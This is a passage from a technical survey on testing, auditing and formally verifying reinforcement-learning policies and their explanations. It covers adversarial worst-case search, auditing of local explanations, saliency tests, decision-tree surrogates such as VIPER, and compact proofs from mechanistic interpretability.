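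Saulières and colleagues prove that no method is likely to avoid this difficulty in general. They start from the problem of finding k + 1 points in a network that are all directly linked to each other, which computer scientists already consider hard. They then construct a task in which an outside force moves the agent around the network, and the agent's final reward is the number of links missing among the points it has visited. The reward can fall to zero only if those points are all linked, so anyone who could quickly find the worst scenario could also quickly find such a group.

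They therefore train a second agent to control the environment and reward it for harming the policy. They score this agent by the fraction of 10,000 random scenarios that turn out no worse for the policy than the scenario it produced. A score of 1 means that no random scenario was worse.

The first test used a frozen lake, where the policy must cross a grid without falling into a hole and slips sideways two times out of three. On a 4 × 4 grid, the hostile agent scored 1 from all seven starting states. Only 243 sequences of slips are possible, and 10,000 random scenarios will almost certainly include all of them, so the agent had found the worst case by this measure. In the drone test, four drones face the wind for six steps, which allows up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ sequences. The average score was 0.94, and even a perfect score would leave nearly all the sequences untested.

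On an 8 × 8 lake, the hostile agent averaged 0.83 over 20 starting states and scored 1 in more than three-quarters of them, so it must have averaged only about 0.14 in the other four. In those four states, about 86% of random scenarios were worse than the supposed worst case. Saulières and colleagues say the low scores came from a part of the lake that the agents had explored little. They warn that explanations will be poorer in states the policy rarely visits, which are also the states a viewer is least likely to see elsewhere.

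On a 7 × 7 lake with a safe route, the hostile agent learned nothing because it could never push the policy into a hole and so never received a positive reward. Saulières and colleagues call this strong evidence of a good policy. On a grid that small, someone can confirm it by tracing every slip that the policy's route allows. On a much larger grid, a hostile agent might also learn nothing even though the policy could fail, because a fall takes a long sequence of unlikely slips that the agent never happened to try.

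### How much an unsuccessful search is worth

A counterexample refutes the claim that a policy never fails, whereas an unsuccessful search supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found a failure if there had been one. If s is the probability that it would have, and q is the probability that the policy can fail, as judged before the search, then finding nothing changes q to

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

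Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a humanoid never falls or that it falls as often as Uesato and colleagues' median agent. If it does fall that often, 10,000 random episodes have only a 9% chance of including a fall, while a search guided by the predictor has about a 95% chance of finding one within 100 episodes. Seeing no falls in the random episodes therefore lowers the probability that the humanoid can fall from 50% to about 48%. If the search finds none, the probability drops from 50% to about 4%.

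That 95% comes from agents whose failures the predictor could anticipate. For a new kind of failure, s could be close to zero, and the same clean search would leave the probability near 50%. Testers can measure s by planting known faults in a policy and counting how many the search finds, but the result applies only to faults like the ones they planted. Only an exhaustive check of the domain makes s equal to 1.

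The number of people looking is not a reliable measure of s either. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but players trying to play good Go had little reason to use the ring trick. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before their trained opponent did.

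## How can one tell whether a local explanation is accurate?

A claim about one decision, or about decisions in one small region, should be easier to check than a claim that a policy never fails. How much easier depends on how many situations the explanation covers and whether the checker can run the policy or only see a record of its decisions.

### A region and a rule

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation of a decision as a region Rₓ around the input x and a simple rule gₓ that should match the model's decisions in that region. Suppose a car brakes, and the explanation is that it always brakes when an obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead. The region then contains every state with an obstacle that close, and the rule is "brake".

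Two numbers describe such an explanation. If f is the model and x′ is an input drawn from the situations in which people use it, they are

local error = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ)

coverage = P(x′ ∈ Rₓ)

If 200 of 10,000 recorded states have an obstacle within 10 metres, and the car brakes in 190 of those, the coverage is 2% and the local error is 5%.

It is easy to make either local error or coverage perfect at the expense of the other. If the region contains only x, the local error is zero, because the rule just repeats the decision it was supposed to explain. Coverage is full when the region contains every input, but then the rule has to reproduce the whole model, and if a simple rule could do that, it could replace the model.

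In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) used a method called Anchors to explain a prediction that a 38-year-old farm worker earns no more than $50,000 a year. Anchors looks for a box-shaped region in which the prediction mostly stays the same. With a loose setting, the region contained 7,438 census records and the local error was 5.2%. A strict setting cut the error to 2.1% but left only 1,690 records in the region.

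Many explanations come without a region. A heatmap or a list of feature scores doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to, so there is no error to measure until someone decides that. One option is to choose a distribution of changes to the input and test whether the scores predict their effects. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure of this kind called infidelity. If φ is the list of scores, s is the model's output and I is a randomly chosen change, the infidelity is

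E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Suppose the scores predict that moving an obstacle four metres further away lowers the probability of braking by 0.2, but the probability falls by 0.5. That change contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the average. The same scores might have an infidelity close to zero if the tester moved the obstacle only a few centimetres, so an infidelity is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of changes used to compute it.

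### What an outside auditor can check

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who doesn't trust the company that supplies the explanations. The auditor receives n randomly drawn inputs, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, and can't ask about any others. The auditor must estimate the share of explanations whose local error exceeds a threshold γ. They chose a threshold because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average error.

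To check one explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the sample that fall in the explanation's region. If the region's coverage is λ, a sample of n inputs will contain about nλ of them. At a coverage of 2%, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20. At a coverage of one in a million, the auditor would need a sample of about 20 million to get that many.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can't, in general, do better by combining weak evidence from many regions. For any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of inputs, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the procedure fails at least a third of the time, unless the sample grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is now the smallest coverage of any explanation. In their construction, an auditor with too few inputs per region learns nothing about which of several possible models produced the decisions.

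They also show that a sample size proportional to 1/λ is enough, although the other factors can be large. For distinguishing local errors of 9% from 11%, their bound is about 10,000/λ samples, not counting constants and logarithmic factors.

Coverage can be extremely small even for a simple model. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres of nearly equal size, with a third of the data on each. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball around an input and a linear rule, which separates "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary. A large ball takes in so much of the curved spheres that no flat boundary fits, while a ball small enough to avoid this contains hardly any data. For any input on the outer sphere in d dimensions, either the local error is at least 1/6 or the coverage is at most

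3^(1−d)

With d = 10, about 1 in 20,000 inputs falls in the region, so the auditor would need about 200,000 inputs to find ten there. With d = 30, the fraction is about 1.5 in 10¹⁴, and the auditor would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ inputs.

Real camera images are far from evenly spread over their thousands of dimensions, so the number of pixels is the wrong dimension to use in this formula. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still expect explanations of image models to have tiny coverage, but they argue this from published examples and don't measure it.

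The results are also limited to classifiers with two possible answers, though the lower bound carries over to models with more. The lower bound describes the worst case, so some models and explanations will be easier to audit. It doesn't apply to an auditor who can query the model or inspect its internals, and it doesn't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a rule. Passing the audit wouldn't establish that an explanation is honest, because if a harmless feature always occurs together with a questionable one, a rule that mentions only the harmless feature can match every decision.

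*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of when auditing is hard, for explanations whose rule is a single answer, such as "brake". The difficulty depends on how many inputs someone could pick so that none lies in another's region. If that number is at most α, then the inputs whose regions have coverage λ or less make up at most 2λα of the data. With α = 20 and λ = 0.05%, this is 2%, so an auditor who only needs a small average error can ignore these tiny regions. If the explanations use many small regions that don't overlap, α is very large and the pessimistic result still applies.

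The problem changes if the auditor can trust the company's answers. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, assume that the company answers truthfully and that the auditor can choose the inputs. Suppose a lender's model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, and the auditor wants to know whether postcode has any weight. The auditor asks for a counterfactual, the closest input that would get the opposite decision. The shortest way to the cutoff changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the counterfactual has a different postcode if and only if postcode has weight, and one query is enough to find out. With anchors, by contrast, the auditor may in the worst case learn nothing more than from the decisions alone. The counterfactual method depends on the model being linear, and a neural network that drives a car is not linear.

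### Does the same explanation always go with the same decision?

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two tests that need only a sample of decisions and explanations. Suppose a program labels a photo "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

- Consistency is the probability that another photo with the same explanation gets the same label.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another photo containing a zebra gets the same label, whatever explanation comes with it.

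For example, a program might label 100 photos of zebras. Sixty have the explanation "contains a zebra", and the program labels them all "savannah". The other forty have the explanation "contains a fence", and the program labels thirty of them "zoo" and ten "savannah". The zebra explanation is 100% consistent because all sixty photos with that explanation get the same label. It is only 70% sufficient because all 100 photos contain a zebra, but only 70 are labelled "savannah". For explanations that give a region and a single answer, sufficiency is one minus the local error.

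Both tests compare inputs that share an explanation, so they fail if explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues tried them on a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One explanation method highlighted every word of the review. This method is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, because identical reviews would get identical labels. But no two reviews were the same, so its estimated scores were both zero. A method that highlighted only the word with the most weight scored 0.69 and 0.71.

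No better estimate could solve this. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give the same explanations on every finite sample even when one is perfectly faithful and the other has a consistency and sufficiency of only 0.5. A method is easier to check when it uses fewer distinct explanations. In one test, they explained decision trees by the trees' own branches, so the true score was 1. A tree with 64 end points needed very few samples for an accurate estimate, while one with 2,048 needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach even 0.9.

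The scores also depend on which cases are in the sample. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods on one population and SHAP on the other. Explanations of a policy therefore have to be retested whenever the mix of states it visits changes.

### A procedure for someone who can run the policy

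A tester who can query the policy can generate states in the region instead of waiting for them to turn up, so low coverage no longer makes the error hard to measure.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses a taxi game that is small enough to show the whole procedure. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. In one of them, the taxi and the passenger are both at landmark R, and a well-trained agent picks the passenger up. Suppose the explanation is that the agent does this because both are at R, and that the destination doesn't matter.

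1. Write down the region, the rule and the coverage. The region consists of four states, one for each destination, and the rule is "pick up". That is 0.8% of all states. But if rides last 12 steps on average and a quarter of them start with a passenger at R, the agent spends one step in 48 there, so the coverage is about 2%.
2. Draw states from the region and compare the policy's actions with the rule. Here the tester can try all four. The agent picks up the passenger in three. The exception is probably the state in which R is also the destination, which can't occur during a ride. In that case the local error is 25% if every state counts equally and zero if states count by how often they occur.
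3. Change the features that supposedly matter, one at a time. If the taxi is one row further down, or the passenger is at another landmark, the agent drives instead of picking up.
4. Replace the action during real runs and measure the effect on the reward. The game usually charges 1 point per step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and pays 20 for a delivery. A random wrong action at this moment costs 3.2 points on average if the agent then drives perfectly. The decision depends on very specific conditions, but one mistake is not a disaster.
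5. Compute the exact region in which the action stays the same. It contains three states, and finding it takes 22 queries.
6. Try to prove that the listed features force the action. The positions of the taxi and passenger don't, because of the exception in step 2. If that exception is the impossible state, excluding it makes the claim true, and the three remaining queries prove it.

Most regions are too large to try every state, but the formula for clean runs also applies to step 2. If 300 random states from the region show no disagreement, the local error is below 1% with 95% confidence, however small the coverage. The states must resemble those that really occur in the region, which is difficult with images. Anchors tests an image by combining its pixels with other images, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe the results as completely unrealistic.

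Step 5 is Elashkin and Grumberg's own contribution. Their program starts from one state and tries every smallest possible change, such as moving the taxi by one square. If the policy's action stays the same, the program continues from the new state. Otherwise, it records a boundary. It stops when there are no changes left to try. Because the program queries the policy at every state in the region, the result supports the claim that a deterministic policy takes the same action throughout the region.

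A large region isn't always a good sign. Picking up a passenger should depend on exact positions, so a region of three states makes sense for that action. In another state, the trained agent drove south, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent in the same state drove north, away from the passenger, and any single change to the state changed its action. Some of the 125 states may never occur, because only 404 of the game's 500 states are reachable.

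The search takes longer as the region grows. It also depends on how the user divides the state into variables. If the variables are raw pixels, the smallest change is a slightly different shade in one pixel, and a region made of such changes would be hard to interpret.

### Testing a heatmap by changing the game

Researchers often skip step 3. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on heatmaps called saliency maps. The claims came from 11 papers, and only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as a claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

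Atrey and colleagues recommend putting each claim in a form that an experiment can contradict: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a particular feature, which makes it behave in a particular way. They tested such claims by editing the state of the game and checking whether the result fitted. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which can produce a screen that the game would never show.

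The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and a bright patch over the tunnel on a heatmap seems to show that the agent is aiming there. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. Instead, the patch became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The agent might still aim at some tunnels, but the heatmap is poor evidence that it has learned to aim at tunnels in general.

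The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. Each change made the agent play worse, to differing degrees, but the heatmaps hardly changed. The agent therefore did depend on the score, but the heatmaps didn't show how badly a false score would affect its play.

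In the last test, people watching the heatmaps thought enemies lit up when they came close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested.

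The choice of edit limits what this kind of test can show. Moving an enemy also changes which paths are open, so the action may change mainly because of the paths. If the action stays the same, the feature didn't matter for that edit in that state, but it may matter with a different edit or in another state.

### Randomising the steps that supposedly matter

Some explanations identify important moments in a run rather than important features. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network that, at each step, either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. The network learns to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the total reward the same. The steps where it lets the agent act are the critical ones.

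This suggests two checks. If the other steps are unimportant, randomising them all should leave the reward unchanged. Across ten games, doing so changed the average reward by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% in the worst game. Randomising the critical steps should lower the reward a lot. Cheng and colleagues disrupted agents during the 10% of steps that each of several methods ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's ranking, by 36 points when steps were ranked by the gap between the best and average Q-values, and by less than one point when they were ranked by the agent's estimate of the state's value. The methods were much closer in the strategy game StarCraft II, with drops of 83, 72 and 77 points.

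For policy summaries, this test is a useful way to check whether an importance score picks out the right moments, and it doesn't need the agent's Q-values. But it measures average reward, so it can miss a rare crash. Cheng and colleagues note that their method can miss two steps whose good and bad effects cancel out. The test also needs a simulator, because letting a real car steer at random to find out which moments matter would be dangerous.

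### Proving that a few features are enough

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, replace sampling with proof. An explanation is a set E of features for which

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = a

Here v is the original input, N is the network and a is the action N selects for v. As long as the listed features keep their values, changing the other features cannot change the action.

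To find such a set, the program starts with all the features and tries removing them one by one. After each removal, it uses a verifier, a tool that reasons about all possible inputs at once, to check whether any values of the removed features would change the action. If so, the program puts the last feature back. A state with nine features therefore takes nine checks, but each check can take very long for a large network.

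Even a proved explanation may not be the only one. Bassan and colleagues describe a toy network with three inputs, all set to 1. Fixing the first two inputs guarantees the output, though fixing either one alone does not. Fixing only the third also guarantees it. Someone who saw only the first explanation might conclude that the third input was irrelevant.

One can explain a run of several steps by explaining each step separately and combining the results. This is sound but wasteful, because it doesn't use what one state determines about the next. For example, if a robot's target doesn't move, fixing the target's position at the first step fixes it for the whole run. The table compares this approach with one that accounts for the links between states, on a simulated grid and on a robot that navigates using laser readings.

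| Task | Features needed, steps explained separately | Features needed, run explained as a whole | Average time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 35 | 7 | 39 seconds |
| Robot | 17 | 5 | 267 seconds |

In one eight-step run on a grid, fixing five of the 64 feature values was enough to guarantee every action. When Bassan and colleagues used the popular methods LIME and SHAP to select the same number of features, those features often did not guarantee the actions.

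These networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for the grid and two of 32 for the robot, and the longest run had 14 steps. The proofs for whole runs also depend on a correct description of how each state leads to the next. An explanation with no error can still have almost no coverage. For example, one that requires a laser reading of exactly 3.2174 metres may never apply again.

### Between the regions and beyond the next step

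A set of accurate local explanations does not cover states outside their regions. In the spheres example, the outer sphere holds a third of the data, and an explanation of an input on that sphere with a local error below 1/6 covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. Covering the outer sphere alone would therefore take at least 3^(d−2) explanations, which is 6,561 in ten dimensions and about 2 × 10¹³ in thirty.

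It's tempting to fill the gaps by applying a rule outside its region. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows why this is risky by splitting a rule's overall error into two parts:

overall error = coverage × error inside + (1 − coverage) × error outside

A local explanation with a small error inside its region can have any amount of error outside it. For example, a rule that is always right on the 1% of inputs it covers but wrong on half of the rest has an overall error of 49.5%. A policy can therefore fail on inputs between the explained regions, however many accurate local explanations it has.

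Explaining every step of a recorded run doesn't solve this, because a slightly different run passes through different states. Suppose one explanation is that a car within 50 centimetres of the lane's centre steers straight, and that the same is true at the next step. Both are perfectly accurate. But if a gust of wind can move the car by 20 centimetres, a car that starts 40 centimetres from the centre may end up 60 centimetres away, where neither explanation applies. To predict two steps, someone has to show that every state in the first region leads to a state in the second:

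if x ∈ R₁ and the policy acts, then the next state is in R₂

None of the measures of local error tests this condition. Elashkin and Grumberg build their regions from states that look alike, whether or not the policy can move from one to another. They leave an extension to whole trajectories for future work.

Small errors also add up. If a rule matches the policy in 99% of states and its errors are independent, it predicts 100 steps in a row correctly only 37% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, because after one wrong prediction, the later predictions start from a state that the real policy would not have reached.

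One solution is to define the region by the policy's movements instead of by similarity. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* uses all states within N moves of the current one, so the region covers the agent from one step to the next in every run of up to N steps. However, the number of possible runs grows quickly with N. After N moves the agent may leave the region, which requires computing a new explanation from its new state.

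## Can one explanation cover the whole policy?

A surrogate is a complete policy that imitates the network. It gives an action for every state, so it leaves no gaps between regions. It can also be simple enough for a program to prove properties of it. But the proof applies only to the surrogate, and the network may act differently in the states that matter most.

Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates for policies. Half of them use decision trees, and nine use graphs.

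### Training a decision tree to copy a network

A decision tree chooses an action by asking yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that extracts such a tree from a trained network:

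1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Draw a training set from the record, picking each state with a probability proportional to the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the Q-value of the network's own choice.
3. Train a tree to predict the network's actions on that set.
4. Run the tree, label each state it visits with the action the network would take there, add these states to the record and go back to step 2.
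5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in testing.

Step 4 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can reach states the network never visits, and it has to learn what to do there. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the weight in step 2 equals the HIGHLIGHTS importance score. The weight focuses the tree's training on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return.

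Bastani and colleagues show why plain agreement with the network is a poor target for a surrogate. In a simplified version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A door near the left end leads to a prize of 300 points, and the right end has a prize of just over 299. The network walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but gets nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but scores less than a point below the network.

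They also prove a bound on the surrogate's performance. With high probability, after enough rounds, at least one of the surrogates satisfies

surrogate's return ≥ network's return − Tε − C

Here T is the number of steps in a run, ε is the average weighted error on the training states, and C is a remainder that grows very slowly. With 200 steps and an average error of 0.01 points, Tε is 2 points. The bound concerns average return, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail disastrously in rare runs. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also requires a kind of training that doesn't exist for decision trees, so it doesn't apply to VIPER's trees, although it inspired the method that produces them.

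The trees did well in practice. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) played the Atari game Pong perfectly, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do so. A three-node tree could balance a pole on a moving cart. On the harder task of controlling a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

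Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player must keep it from hitting the floor. They wanted to show that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from wherever the ball returns, so the tree never loses. The tree's tests divide the possible states into regions with one action each, so the ball and paddle follow linear equations within each region. A solver can then search all the starting states at once for one from which the ball doesn't return in time.

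The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each verification took less than five seconds.

A tree that a solver can handle may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the questions behind one of VIPER's decisions but can't work through a whole deep tree in their heads. Some of that size is unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

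### How closely do rules and graphs match?

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses a few if-then rules to summarise the policy of an agent that has to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid without stepping into lava. The agent's network takes an image of the whole grid as input, while the rules refer only to a 3 × 2 block of squares in front of the agent. The agent reached the goal in 97% of its test runs, and the rules predicted with 80% accuracy whether it would turn or go forward.

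The rule "turn if there is a wall ahead" matched the agent's behaviour only 58% of the time, while "turn if there is lava ahead" matched it 99% of the time. But the agent can only turn or go forward, so whenever the lava rule is wrong, the agent steps into the lava and dies.

A graph can also show what happens after each action. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes how to build one, called an abstract policy graph, from recorded states. The method first groups the states by the action the agent takes, then keeps splitting groups by whichever on-off feature makes the largest difference to the agent's expected reward, until no feature makes much difference within any group. Each group becomes a point on the graph, and arrows show how often the agent moves from one group to another.

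The graph was tested on a manufacturing task with 32,768 states, in which the agent makes items out of other items. With data from 10% of the states in which the task was unfinished, the graph correctly classified more than 93% of features as important or unimportant to a decision, and with data from 80%, it correctly classified 98.7%. The graph also predicted later actions reliably when every action had a fixed outcome, but when chance played a part, its predictions got worse the further ahead they went. One reason is that the arrows average over all the states in a group. If half the states in a group always lead to group A and the rest always lead to group B, the graph gives every state a 50% chance of leading to each.

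Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, tested a graph more directly by letting it control the agent. The task was again to balance a pole on a cart, and the graph described each state with ten simple conditions, such as "the pole is falling left". At first, the agent often dropped the pole or drove the cart off the track. The conditions couldn't express that a pole may lean and still be stable because the cart is moving. After Climent and colleagues added two conditions to describe this, the agent succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the networks.

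Even so, the graph did not reproduce individual runs well. When the graph and the network started from the same situations, the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. Two policies can therefore succeed equally often while behaving quite differently, so matching success rates are weak evidence that a surrogate explains the original.

### What 99% agreement leaves open

As with a local rule, a tree that agrees with a network on 99% of visited states will disagree with it at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs if the disagreements are independent. If they aren't, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The runs average one disagreement each, but the tree could disagree at every step of one run in a hundred, or exactly once in every run.

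Suppose an obstacle appears once in every run, and the tree and the network disagree only then, about whether to brake. Their agreement is still 99%, but whichever one doesn't brake crashes in every run. If that is the network, someone who studies the tree will wrongly conclude that the car always brakes for obstacles.

The second mistake is more dangerous in an explanation, and simplification makes it more likely. A small tree can make only a few distinctions, so it tends to drop rare exceptions to a common pattern, and a network's failures may be those exceptions.

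VIPER's weights reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they depend on the network's Q-values. For the car that must brake and then steer, those Q-values are equal at the moment the obstacle comes into view. That state therefore has zero weight, and VIPER never includes it in a training set. The tree's action there depends on what it learned from other states.

### When does a proof about the surrogate cover the network?

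After the solver found the starting position in which the Pong tree could miss the ball, Bastani and colleagues checked the original network and found that it did not fail there, but they say they have no way of knowing whether it fails elsewhere. The counterexample and the later proof that the repaired tree never loses both apply only to the tree.

One solution is to run the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the policy in use, although performance may suffer, as it did slightly for half-cheetah. The tree may also depend on another program for its inputs. Bastani and colleagues' Atari tree uses seven numbers, including the ball's position and velocity, that a separate program extracts from the screen. A proof about the tree doesn't cover that program's mistakes.

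As a compromise, McCarthy and colleagues suggest keeping the network but imposing some of the rules on it. If a program forces the agent to turn whenever lava is ahead, a rule that used to hold 99% of the time now always holds. This prevents deaths from walking into lava, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal.

Someone who wants to keep the network unchanged has to bound how much its actions differ from the tree's. If the two take the same action in every state that the tree can reach from the permitted starts, they produce the same runs, and anything proved about the tree's runs is true of the network's. Approximate agreement can be enough if the proof allows for errors. Suppose a proof shows that a tree keeps a car in its lane even if every steering command is off by up to 2 degrees. The proof also covers the network if its command is within 2 degrees of the tree's in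 every state that a car with such errors could reach.

Proving this means analysing the network over all those states, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. This proof may still be easier than proving safety directly, because it compares two outputs for the same state and doesn't require following the car over time.

Random testing can't replace that proof, and the tree adds little to a claim about how often the network fails. Suppose the tree provably never fails, and the network agrees with it at every step of 3,000 random runs. We can then be 95% confident that the network departs from the tree in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and it can fail only in those. But this also means the network never failed in the 3,000 runs, so a tester could get the same bound without the tree, by counting failures.

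### Why explain the network at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model.

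Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether people will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs fairly well, even though the model never uses race.

Rudin instead recommends building models that people can understand in the first place. For example, she compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, with three simple rules about age and past crimes. The rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, but she acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision.

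Saulières counts 54 works that learn understandable policies directly, more than build surrogates. McCarthy and colleagues prefer to explain a network afterwards, because an understandable policy may perform worse and they think performance should come first when safety is at stake. Results for decision trees suggest that the loss in performance depends on the task. Bastani and colleagues' trees matched the networks on Pong and pole balancing, where a few numbers describe the state, but policies that work from camera images are a much harder case.

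A readable policy can still be unsafe. The 31-node Pong tree was small enough to print on a page, but no one noticed its flaw until a solver searched for one.

Rudin's argument is convincing for explanations meant to reproduce every output. But an explanation can be simpler than the network and still be true everywhere if it is less specific. Suppose someone proves that whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, the network brakes at between 3 and 8 metres per second squared. If 3 is always enough to stop in time, this bound certifies that the car will do so, even though it doesn't predict exactly how hard the car will brake or explain how the network picks a value within the range.

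### Is the whole policy harder to explain than one decision?

Another simple claim that can hold everywhere is that some features never matter. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find the features that do. For a single decision, they look for a smallest set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the others take. For the whole model f, they look for a smallest set S that does this for every input:

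for all inputs x and z: f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

The left side is the output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z. If a lender's model satisfies this condition for a set that leaves out postcode, postcode never affects its decisions.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the global question, which covers every input, is harder than the local one for some types of model but not for others.

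| Model | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy (polynomial time) | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy (polynomial time) |
| Neural network | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

"Hard" here means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The results assume the standard conjectures of complexity theory, including P ≠ NP. They cover models with on-off features and two possible outputs, though many also hold for numerical features.

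The global question is easier for trees and networks because it has only one minimal answer. Suppose the features in S₁ are enough to determine the output, and so are the features in S₂. Any feature missing from S₁ can change without affecting the output, and so can any feature missing from S₂. The features that S₁ and S₂ share are therefore enough to determine the output, so removing unneeded features one at a time, in any order, leads to the smallest set.

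A single decision can have a huge number of minimal explanations. Suppose a car brakes if at least 10 of its 20 sensors detect an obstacle. When all 20 do, any 10 are enough to guarantee braking, so the decision has 184,756 minimal explanations. In less regular cases these explanations differ in size, and a program may have to search a vast number of sets of inputs to find the smallest.

The drawback of a global set is that it must include every feature that matters for even one input. In the same car, each of the 20 sensors can change the decision for some input, so the smallest global set contains all of them and rules none out. For a policy that works from camera images, the set probably includes nearly every pixel.

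### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove how often a network is right. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internal numbers, what algorithm it runs. Gross and colleagues reason that people who understand the algorithm should be able to prove something about the network with less work than running it on every input would take.

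Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever number gets the most attention.

This makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues show that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. The proof then only has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism and assume the worst case for everything the mechanism leaves unexplained.

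| Proof | Computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof based on three numbers takes about four million times less computation than the full check and loses fewer than five percentage points. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

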